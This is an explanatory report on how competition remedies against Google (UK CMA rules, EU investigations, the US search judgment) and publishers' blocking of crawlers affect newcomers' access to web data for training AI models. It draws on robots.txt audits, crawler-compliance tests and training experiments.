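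The gap between large AI developers and small ones is much wider. According to Cloudflare, ClaudeBot reached about 98 times as many pages as PerplexityBot. Part of that gap must reflect budgets and plans rather than blocking. Common Crawl, for example, deliberately collects only a sample of the web each month. Cloudflare's figures count the pages each crawler reached, but not the pages its operator wanted and could not get.

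### Six interventions

The American case was about how Google kept its dominance in search, while the British rules and the publishers' lawsuits are about what Google does with the pages it crawls.

| Intervention | Remedy or possible remedy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Letting sites refuse Google** | | |
| UK publisher requirement | Controls over the use of pages in Google's AI | Due to take effect on December 3, with page-by-page controls due in March 2027 |
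| EU antitrust investigation | Could limit Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos | Opened December 2025 and still open in June 2026 |
| US publishers' lawsuits | Damages, and orders against using articles in AI answers as a condition of search | Google has asked a judge to reject the claims |
| **Giving rivals Google's data** | | |
| US search judgment | Index data, user data and search results for "qualified competitors" | Under appeal |
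| EU Digital Markets Act decision | Search records for rival search engines and chatbots | Google has appealed |
| UK data portability requirement | Users can send their own search data to another company | Imposed June 17 |

### The British rules

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. This lets the regulator write rules for the company without first proving that it broke competition law. The CMA proposed its first rules in January 2026 and imposed a rule for publishers on June 3.

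The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let sites withhold their pages from both training and grounding, without presenting them worse in ordinary search. Sites must be able to do this for single pages or whole directories. For example, the forum could let AI Overviews use its general guides but not its members' threads. Google must also credit its sources clearly and tell sites how often people see and click on their links in AI answers. Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google added the click figures on December 1, two days before the deadline.

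Google opposed several parts of the rule. It said publishers who could refuse training and grounding separately would be "free-riding", keeping the visits that AI answers bring while withholding the text that makes the answers possible. The CMA did not require separate controls for the two uses. Google also argued that letting sites refuse fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, could make Google worse at judging how relevant their pages were. Cloudflare replied that Google should keep its ranking models separate from its AI models, even if that meant duplicating them. The CMA included fine-tuning in the rule. Google later told the CMA that it did not expect to have to build an extra control, which suggests the burden was lighter than Google had first implied.

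Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. Publishers could then block the AI crawler with their own software, charge Google for its access, and count its visits in their own logs. Google called this an extreme structural remedy that would be costly and disrupt search. Microsoft also thought it disproportionate, though Cloudflare says Microsoft's Bingbot combines search and AI crawling.

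Palmieri and Hufnagel object that Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers. The CMA answers that those are far smaller, citing figures for May 2025 in which Googlebot made about half of all web crawls and Google's other crawlers together made less than 8%. Fetching the whole web a second time would cost Google money, and the small extra cost to each site would add up across the web.

The CMA also pointed out that splitting the crawler would not remove the need to trust Google. A site that wants to appear in search must still give the search crawler a copy of its pages, and Google could use that copy internally for AI. Separate crawlers would improve a publisher's records and bargaining position, but someone would still have to check how Google uses the copy.

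The rule has a gap that could hurt newcomers. Google may not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may still use open datasets that contain the site's pages. The CMA reasoned that such datasets are available to everyone. A forum that wants to keep its threads out of Google's models may therefore block Common Crawl as well, and start-ups and universities would then lose those threads too.

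Some publishers doubt that opting out is a realistic choice because AI Overviews are so prominent. They want the CMA to set fair terms for payment instead. The CMA has told Parliament that it will consider "further measures, including work on payment for content" if the new controls do not secure a fair exchange.

The CMA imposed two more rules on Google on June 17. One, set out in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI answers. The other covers data portability. The CMA has also consulted on a rule about users' choice of search engine and was analysing the responses in October (CMA, *Google’s general search services*, 2026).

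### The European investigation and the publishers' lawsuits

The European Commission opened its investigation on December 9, 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse while keeping their search traffic. It is also looking at YouTube, where creators must let Google use their videos, but YouTube's terms forbid rival developers from training on them. The CMA was still monitoring the case when it issued its June decision.

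In the YouTube part of the case, the Commission could let creators refuse Google the use of their videos, which would leave Google with less data, or make Google open YouTube to other developers. The second option would be far more useful to companies such as Nvidia and Snap, which creators are suing for downloading YouTube videos.

In the United States, the online education company Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, sued that September. Both argue that Google abuses its power in search by making publishers supply material for AI answers, which then keep readers from visiting the publishers' sites. Google has asked a judge to reject a media company's claims over AI Overviews, according to PYMNTS.

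These suits depend partly on whether ordinary search and AI answers are separate products. If they are, Google could be using its power over search to obtain content for its AI answers. Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product rather than a collection of separable features. Its new setting makes that position harder to defend, since a site can now leave the AI features and stay in the rest of search. But the setting may also help Google, because publishers that could have opted out after June 2026 will find it harder to claim that Google forced them to take part.

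### The US search judgment

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in a case brought by the US Department of Justice that Google had used unlawful tactics to keep its dominance in search. In September 2025 he ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" certain data from its search index and about how people use search, but not data about advertisements, Fortune (2025) reports. A technical committee will help enforce the order. Google must also supply search results and search ads for competitors to show to their own users. Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

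Both AI companies and search engines can qualify to receive Google's data. *Google Must Share Data With AI Rivals* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity as possible recipients. A university that only wanted to train a model would probably not count as a competitor.

The index data is closer to an annotated list of web addresses than to a copy of the web. Particle.news' *Google Seeks Stay of Court-Ordered Search Data Sharing* lists web addresses, the dates when Google first and last crawled each page, and spam scores among the contents. A newcomer could use this data to find good pages and avoid junk, which would save it a great deal of crawling. It would still have to fetch the text itself, and sites could still block its crawler.

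The syndicated results might be useful sooner. With a court's backing, a qualified competitor could get from Google the kind of results that SerpApi's customers now buy. Those results would help a chatbot find pages to answer questions, but the developer would not necessarily have permission to train on the excerpts.

Google appealed the antitrust ruling in January 2026 and asked to delay sharing its data until the appeal was over, but it was willing to follow the rest of the order. Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports Google's argument that sharing would expose trade secrets it could never recover, even if it won. Google also said that the order "would jeopardize user privacy for hundreds of millions of Americans", according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*.

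Judge Mehta refused Google's request on May 7 because sharing was still months away and the harm it would do was not yet known. MLex (2026) reports that the Department of Justice must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again. By October the two sides were arguing over the details. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that the enforcers wanted more than the judge had ordered.

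The Department of Justice and a group of states have also appealed, seeking to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to throw out the entire monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. By then, a newcomer that had planned its product around the September 2025 ruling would have waited 15 months.

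### Search records under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, requires Google to share data about what people search for and which results they choose. In 2026 the European Commission decided how Google must do this. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), Google must provide rival search engines and AI chatbots with new records every day for five years, at prices based on its costs. The records include the searcher's location down to a district or small region.

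Google wanted to leave out more than 90% of the different queries people type, and the Commission refused. The disagreement is hard to settle because the rare queries Google would leave out are both the most useful and the most revealing. A small search engine already receives plenty of searches for the weather, but it may never receive one about an unusual boiler fault, so it has no data on which page answers that question. A rare query can also contain a name, a village and an illness, which would reveal who typed it even after the account details were removed.

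In September Google appealed against a European Commission requirement to share people's search history, saying the data would be shared "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). In the same statement, Google said the Commission's decisions would weaken security on Android phones.

Google's privacy objection is a strong argument against sharing queries, especially with many small companies whose security may be poor. It hardly applies to a list of public web addresses, which reveals nothing about who searched for them. Google's concern about trade secrets is more relevant to that list, since spam scores could help spammers as well as rivals. A court could therefore uphold one part of the American order and narrow another.

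The UK's data portability rule avoids much of the privacy problem. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give a third party a person's search data free of charge if that person agrees. But a start-up would have to persuade each person individually, and would get data only on those who agreed. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that its proposed rules would do little to give search competitors critical data.

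### What newcomers would gain

The two kinds of remedy would narrow Google's lead in different ways. When a newspaper withdraws its articles from Gemini, Google has less text, but start-ups don't get any more. If the newspaper then sells licences that only large developers can afford, publishers would gain bargaining power, as the CMA intends, but the gap between rich and poor developers could grow.

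Data sharing gives newcomers information they lack, but much of it helps them run a search engine rather than train a language model. The information also becomes less valuable as more sites refuse crawlers. Suppose Google's index lists 100,000 threads on the home-repair forum. If the forum admits any well-behaved crawler, a start-up can use the list to collect the most useful threads cheaply. If the forum admits only Googlebot, the start-up can't read the threads even though it knows where they are.

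The remedies can also conflict directly. A publisher might use the British controls to keep its articles out of Google's AI answers, while Google still has to supply a rival chatbot with search results that contain excerpts from them. Syndication rules could require Google to pass the publisher's refusal along with the results, which would protect the publisher but leave the rival with less content.

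Google complains that rules aimed at it alone could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The International Centre for Law and Economics raised a similar objection with the CMA, which replied that it was dealing with the effects of Google's power in search. That power justifies treating Google differently from a start-up, but it is a weaker reason for treating Google differently from OpenAI, whose crawler reached more than half as many pages as Google's in Cloudflare's figures.

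Google also told the CMA that the reporting duties it faced could divert money from innovation and investment in Britain. The CMA responded by dropping the requirement for an initial outside audit and letting Google report once a year after the first year if all goes well. Google says that people are more satisfied with search and search more often since it added AI. That may well be true, but a summary that people like can still deprive its sources of readers. The CMA is concerned that if publishers earn less from their sites, there will be less material worth summarising.

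Cloudflare proposes that sites state separate preferences for search indexing, training and grounding. RSL, the licensing standard that Reddit supports, has adopted the same categories. If the forum applied the same preferences to every company, a new search engine could crawl it on the same terms as Google, even if the forum had never heard of it. A new AI developer would benefit only if the forum allowed training. If the forum refused, Google would lose its special access, but the new developer would still have to look elsewhere for text.

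## What measurements show about who can still collect web data

If access rules favour the largest data holders, more of the web should be closed to newcomers than to Google or OpenAI, and the missing text should make newcomers' models worse. Researchers have tested only parts of these claims. The evidence that more of the web is closed to newcomers is mixed, and the few experiments on missing text have found small effects on models so far.

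### The 2024 audit

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 websites whose text appears in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three free training datasets filtered from Common Crawl. Nearly 4,000 were the sites that supplied the most text, and 10,000 were chosen at random. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

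In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets came from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI organisation. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites changed most. Nearly 45% of the text from the largest news sites was restricted, up from 3%.

Terms of service were stricter, and 45% to 55% of the text came from sites whose terms limited crawling or AI use. This estimate is rough because software classified the terms and the margin of error for RefinedWeb is about 30 percentage points either way. There seems to be no newer count of terms on this scale.

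The robots.txt totals overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted if it refused even one organisation. Among the largest sites in C4, those refusing OpenAI held 25.9% of the text. The figure was 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI training, 4.9% for the smaller developer Cohere, and 1.0% for Google's search crawler.

Google's search crawler has the advantage that critics describe. But site owners tend to block the crawlers they know by name, so Cohere lost access to only about a fifth as much text as OpenAI did. A start-up with an unknown crawler might have lost even less, except on sites that used an asterisk to block all crawlers.

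### Who refuses which crawler now

Later counts vary widely with the choice of sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by the news industry standards body IPTC, covers 504 publishers. According to Search Engine Journal, the marketing software company BuzzStream looked at the biggest British and American news sites. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), who run a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, sampled young software and finance companies in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*.

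| Sites | Date | Refuse GPTBot (OpenAI) | Refuse CCBot (Common Crawl) | Refuse Google-Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million most visited sites | August–September 2025 | 10.6% | 9.5% | 8.9% |
| 504 publishers | 2026 | 38.1% | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| Almost 100 top news sites | Reported January 2026 | 62% | 75% | 46% |
| 569 start-ups | October 2026 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.9% or less |

Most of the web still allows AI crawlers, at least in robots.txt, but many popular sites and news sites do not. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites refuse GPTBot, compared with only 4% of shopping sites. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79% of the top news sites refuse at least one training crawler. Zyte, which sells scraping services, reports in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 64% of newspapers more widely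 name an AI crawler in a blocking rule.

Restrictions have kept growing since the 2024 audit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used old robots.txt files to track reputable news sites and found that the share refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. On the web as a whole, HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025) found that 4.2% of mobile sites mentioned GPTBot in robots.txt in 2025, up from 2.7% a year earlier, though some of those sites mentioned it to allow it.

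Fewer sites in each group refuse Google-Extended than refuse GPTBot or CCBot, although the start-up figures allow for a tie with GPTBot. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset of captioned images, where the same pattern appears. Its counts imply that sites refusing GPTBot supplied nearly half the entries from the 50 largest domains, while sites refusing Google-Extended supplied about 16%.

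IPTC's publishers refuse lesser-known developers' crawlers less often than OpenAI's. Of these publishers, 16.7% refuse the crawler of Ai2, the Seattle nonprofit, 13.4% refuse that of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and 6.3% refuse xAI's. A newcomer that relies on Common Crawl instead of running its own crawler is worse off, because publishers refuse Common Crawl's CCBot more often than any other crawler on the list.

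Developers can also pay for access to sites that block crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of other developers, and they attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. A start-up that cannot pay for a licence would have to do without those papers or crawl them against their wishes.

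These counts cover only robots.txt rules, but a firewall can block a crawler that robots.txt allows. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the names of AI crawlers and found that 16.9% of reputable news sites refused requests from both ClaudeBot and an older Anthropic crawler name. They did not test a crawler that truthfully identified itself by an unfamiliar name, as a start-up's would. Bot detection may restrict such a crawler more than robots.txt does.

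### What obedient developers lose

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60% of the reputable news sites they studied disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with only 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A developer that obeys robots.txt and buys no licences may therefore end up with a larger share of misinformation in its news data.

There are signs of this in FineWeb, a free English dataset that the AI company Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared its releases for 2020 and 2025. The share of text from news sources that a rating service considers highly factual fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. That is a large relative fall, but both shares are tiny, and the comparison does not prove that blocking caused it. The researchers also looked for a decline in educational quality and found a slight improvement.

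Not every crawler obeys robots.txt. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested compliance at Duke University in early 2025. They changed the robots.txt file of one busy university website every two weeks. One version allowed most crawlers into only one section of the site, and a stricter one barred them from the whole site. They then calculated the share of each crawler's requests that the file permitted. Fetching robots.txt itself was always allowed, so a crawler that read a total ban and made no other requests would score 100%.

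| Crawler | Operator | One section allowed | Nothing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome, a browser run by a program | Various | 28% | 1% |

Googlebot is missing because the university exempted it and seven other crawlers. The scores are also uncertain because the experiment used one site, some crawlers made few requests, and anyone can send requests under another crawler's name, which would lower the real crawler's score. About a third of the crawlers in the two stricter tests never fetched robots.txt.

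In an earlier test, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) similarly found that most AI crawlers run by big companies respect robots.txt, while most AI crawlers that fetch a page to answer a user's question do not.

The text a developer loses depends partly on whether it respects sites' refusals. A careful start-up and Anthropic would both stay out of a site whose robots.txt refuses all crawlers, while an anonymous scraper would take the pages. If courts gave robots.txt more legal force, that scraper would face more legal risk, but the careful start-up would be no better off unless site owners then felt safe enough to relax their rules.

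### Publishers' demands on Common Crawl

Common Crawl says its archive holds over 300 billion pages and that more than 10,000 research papers cite it. News publishers object that the archive also supplies commercial AI developers without permission, and they now want Common Crawl to delete old pages as well as stop collecting new ones.

Common Crawl has been slow to delete content. In July 2024 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rightholders, asked it to remove its members' content. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer said about half was gone, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Other publishers received messages saying removal was 50%, 70% and then 80% complete. In its defence, Common Crawl pointed out that it publishes its crawling code and that its crawler identifies itself.

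Publishers put more pressure on Common Crawl in 2026. In April the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today (Bloomberg, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). The group also wants Common Crawl to adopt measures to stop AI companies from using publishers' pages already in the archive (News/Media Alliance, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*). In June a second trade group, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop scraping members' sites and remove their protected material (Southern, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, 2026).

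The demand for deletion matters more to newcomers than the demand to stop crawling. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb with the most educational text. In their sample, over 20% of the text Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from sites that refused its crawler by August 2025. A start-up can still download those old pages. If Common Crawl deleted them, developers with copies could keep using them unless a court or regulator intervened.

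Publishers can fairly reply that they never agreed to supply anyone, and that helping start-ups catch up is not their job. The News/Media Alliance's proposal would at least leave the archive open to historians and other researchers. But Common Crawl would have to start checking who its users are, and commercial start-ups would lose access to the pages along with OpenAI and Google.

### Archives and university researchers

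Researchers often lose access because of rules that sites wrote to restrict AI companies. Longpre and colleagues found that many sites whose terms allow non-commercial use also have a restrictive robots.txt file, which may unintentionally block university crawlers. Site owners who tire of listing AI crawlers one by one sometimes ban all crawlers instead.

Publishers block the Internet Archive less often than Common Crawl, but about 11% of those that IPTC tracks now block its crawlers. Euronews' *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (2026) reports that some publishers do this to keep their pages from AI companies. These blocks also leave gaps in the historical record, which includes the old robots.txt files that studies of blocking depend on.

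Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that these restrictions could concentrate AI development in a few companies that can pay for data, but they do not measure this risk. They also describe the burden that crawlers place on the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and has to pay for servers even though it gives its content away. Crawlers account for 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic, and the bandwidth it uses for images, audio and video has grown by 50% since January 2024.

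### Training with and without the opted-out sites

Losing 8% of the available text may not matter if a model can learn the same things from the other 92%. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in Switzerland by training the same small model on two versions of FineWeb-Edu.

One version of the text was complete. The other excluded every page on sites that refused at least one AI crawler on a list in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when Common Crawl visited. This removed 8% of the text. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on 100 billion tokens.

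Leaving out the opted-out sites made very little difference to average scores on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes from one test, Winogrande, which involves working out who or what a pronoun refers to. That model scored 57.5% on it against 52.2% for the other, a gap that is probably due to chance. Without Winogrande, the model trained on everything leads by about 0.3 points.

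When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%. They had expected a loss on questions about politics and recent changes to facts, but found none. One reason is that other sites republish the news. In the complete dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with a New York Times page, and 0.267% still did after the filtering. Opting out therefore doesn't guarantee that a newspaper's text stays out of a model, and developers that respect the opt-out lose less than they might expect.

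The model trained without the removed sites did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on questions designed to mislead it. It also answered slightly fewer questions about New York Times articles correctly, 27.5% against 28.9% for the model trained with the sites, though it memorised less of the articles' wording.

Medicine showed the clearest loss. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and continued its training with pages from medical sites that had opted out. It scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, compared with 61.4% for a model that continued on permitted text alone. On a set of health and science claims, the first model scored 46.9% and the second 44.5%. The medical pages made almost no difference in a much shorter training run, so their value may grow as a model gets better.

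These models are tiny by current standards. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, both versions scored 32.0%. With scores this close to guessing, the exam may not detect the effect of leaving out data. Both versions also trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment could not show what happens when a developer runs out of permitted text. It used the opt-outs in place in January 2025, and many more sites have opted out since.

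### Models built on open or compliant text

In June 2025, a group led by the nonprofit lab EleutherAI released the Common Pile, a dataset of about eight terabytes that contains only public domain and openly licensed text. The group used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, and reported that they performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which came out in 2023.

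Apertus followed a looser rule that allowed ordinary web pages unless the site had opted out. Its developers reported that its 70-billion-parameter version, released in September 2025, scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, on general language tests.

On these comparisons, the compliant models were one to two years behind Meta's free ones, and further behind the best commercial models. The delay is a poor measure of how much the missing text mattered, because the teams also differed in money, staff and experience. But developers can build a capable model without a licence from Reddit or a newspaper.

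### Permission, computing power or an early start

A few companies could dominate AI development because only they have permission to use the best text, only they can afford the computers, or they collected their data before sites restricted scraping. The evidence for each is uneven.

Permission matters most in news and other specialised fields. OpenAI can crawl newspapers that refuse its competitors, and a start-up building a medical model might lack the journals that have opted out. Permission seems to matter less for general text, because the measured loss from refusals is small and sites refuse obscure crawlers less often than GPTBot.

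Computing power seems to limit universities more than access to data does. Fan and colleagues had free access to both versions of their data, but say an academic budget kept their models small. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so the largest Apertus model took several thousand times as much as each of their 100-billion-token models. Apertus's makers could train it because they had a national supercomputer. But a well-funded start-up can rent computers, so access to data may limit it sooner than it would a university.

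Common Crawl reduces the advantage of starting early, as long as it keeps its old pages. A company that crawled the web in 2022 has copies of many pages that can no longer be crawled, but a newcomer can download some of the same pages from Common Crawl for free. The older company's advantage is in the pages Common Crawl missed. That advantage will grow if publishers get Common Crawl to delete their work, and shrink as the old pages go out of date.

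How strictly a developer chooses to honor opt-outs also affects this advantage. The Apertus developers applied recent opt-outs to much older copies of web pages. A competitor that applies an opt-out only from the day a site announces it keeps all its older copies, so a newcomer with stricter standards starts with less text than the law may allow.

### Effects nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured whether a court ruling or law changed the number of companies entering AI development. It would be difficult to isolate the effect of the Ninth Circuit's April 2022 ruling for hiQ, for example, by comparing the number of new AI companies in California with the number in states outside the circuit. A company can run its crawler from anywhere, and ChatGPT's release seven months after the ruling drew investors to AI everywhere.

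Comparing countries has similar problems. Japan has allowed commercial mining since 2019 and Singapore since 2021, but if they gained more AI developers than their neighbours, the difference could also come from subsidies, the supply of chips or the amount of text in the local language. Developers can also train in one country and sell in another, so a permissive law could help companies that a count of each country's developers would miss.

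A more practical study would follow individual start-ups. Researchers could record which pages a new crawler requests, which sites block it, and whether the company then buys a licence, finds other text or gives up. With the site owners' consent, they could also send the same requests under the names of a well-known crawler and an unknown one, to see whether firewalls block the unknown one more often. Cloudflare already sees when crawlers are blocked on the sites it serves.
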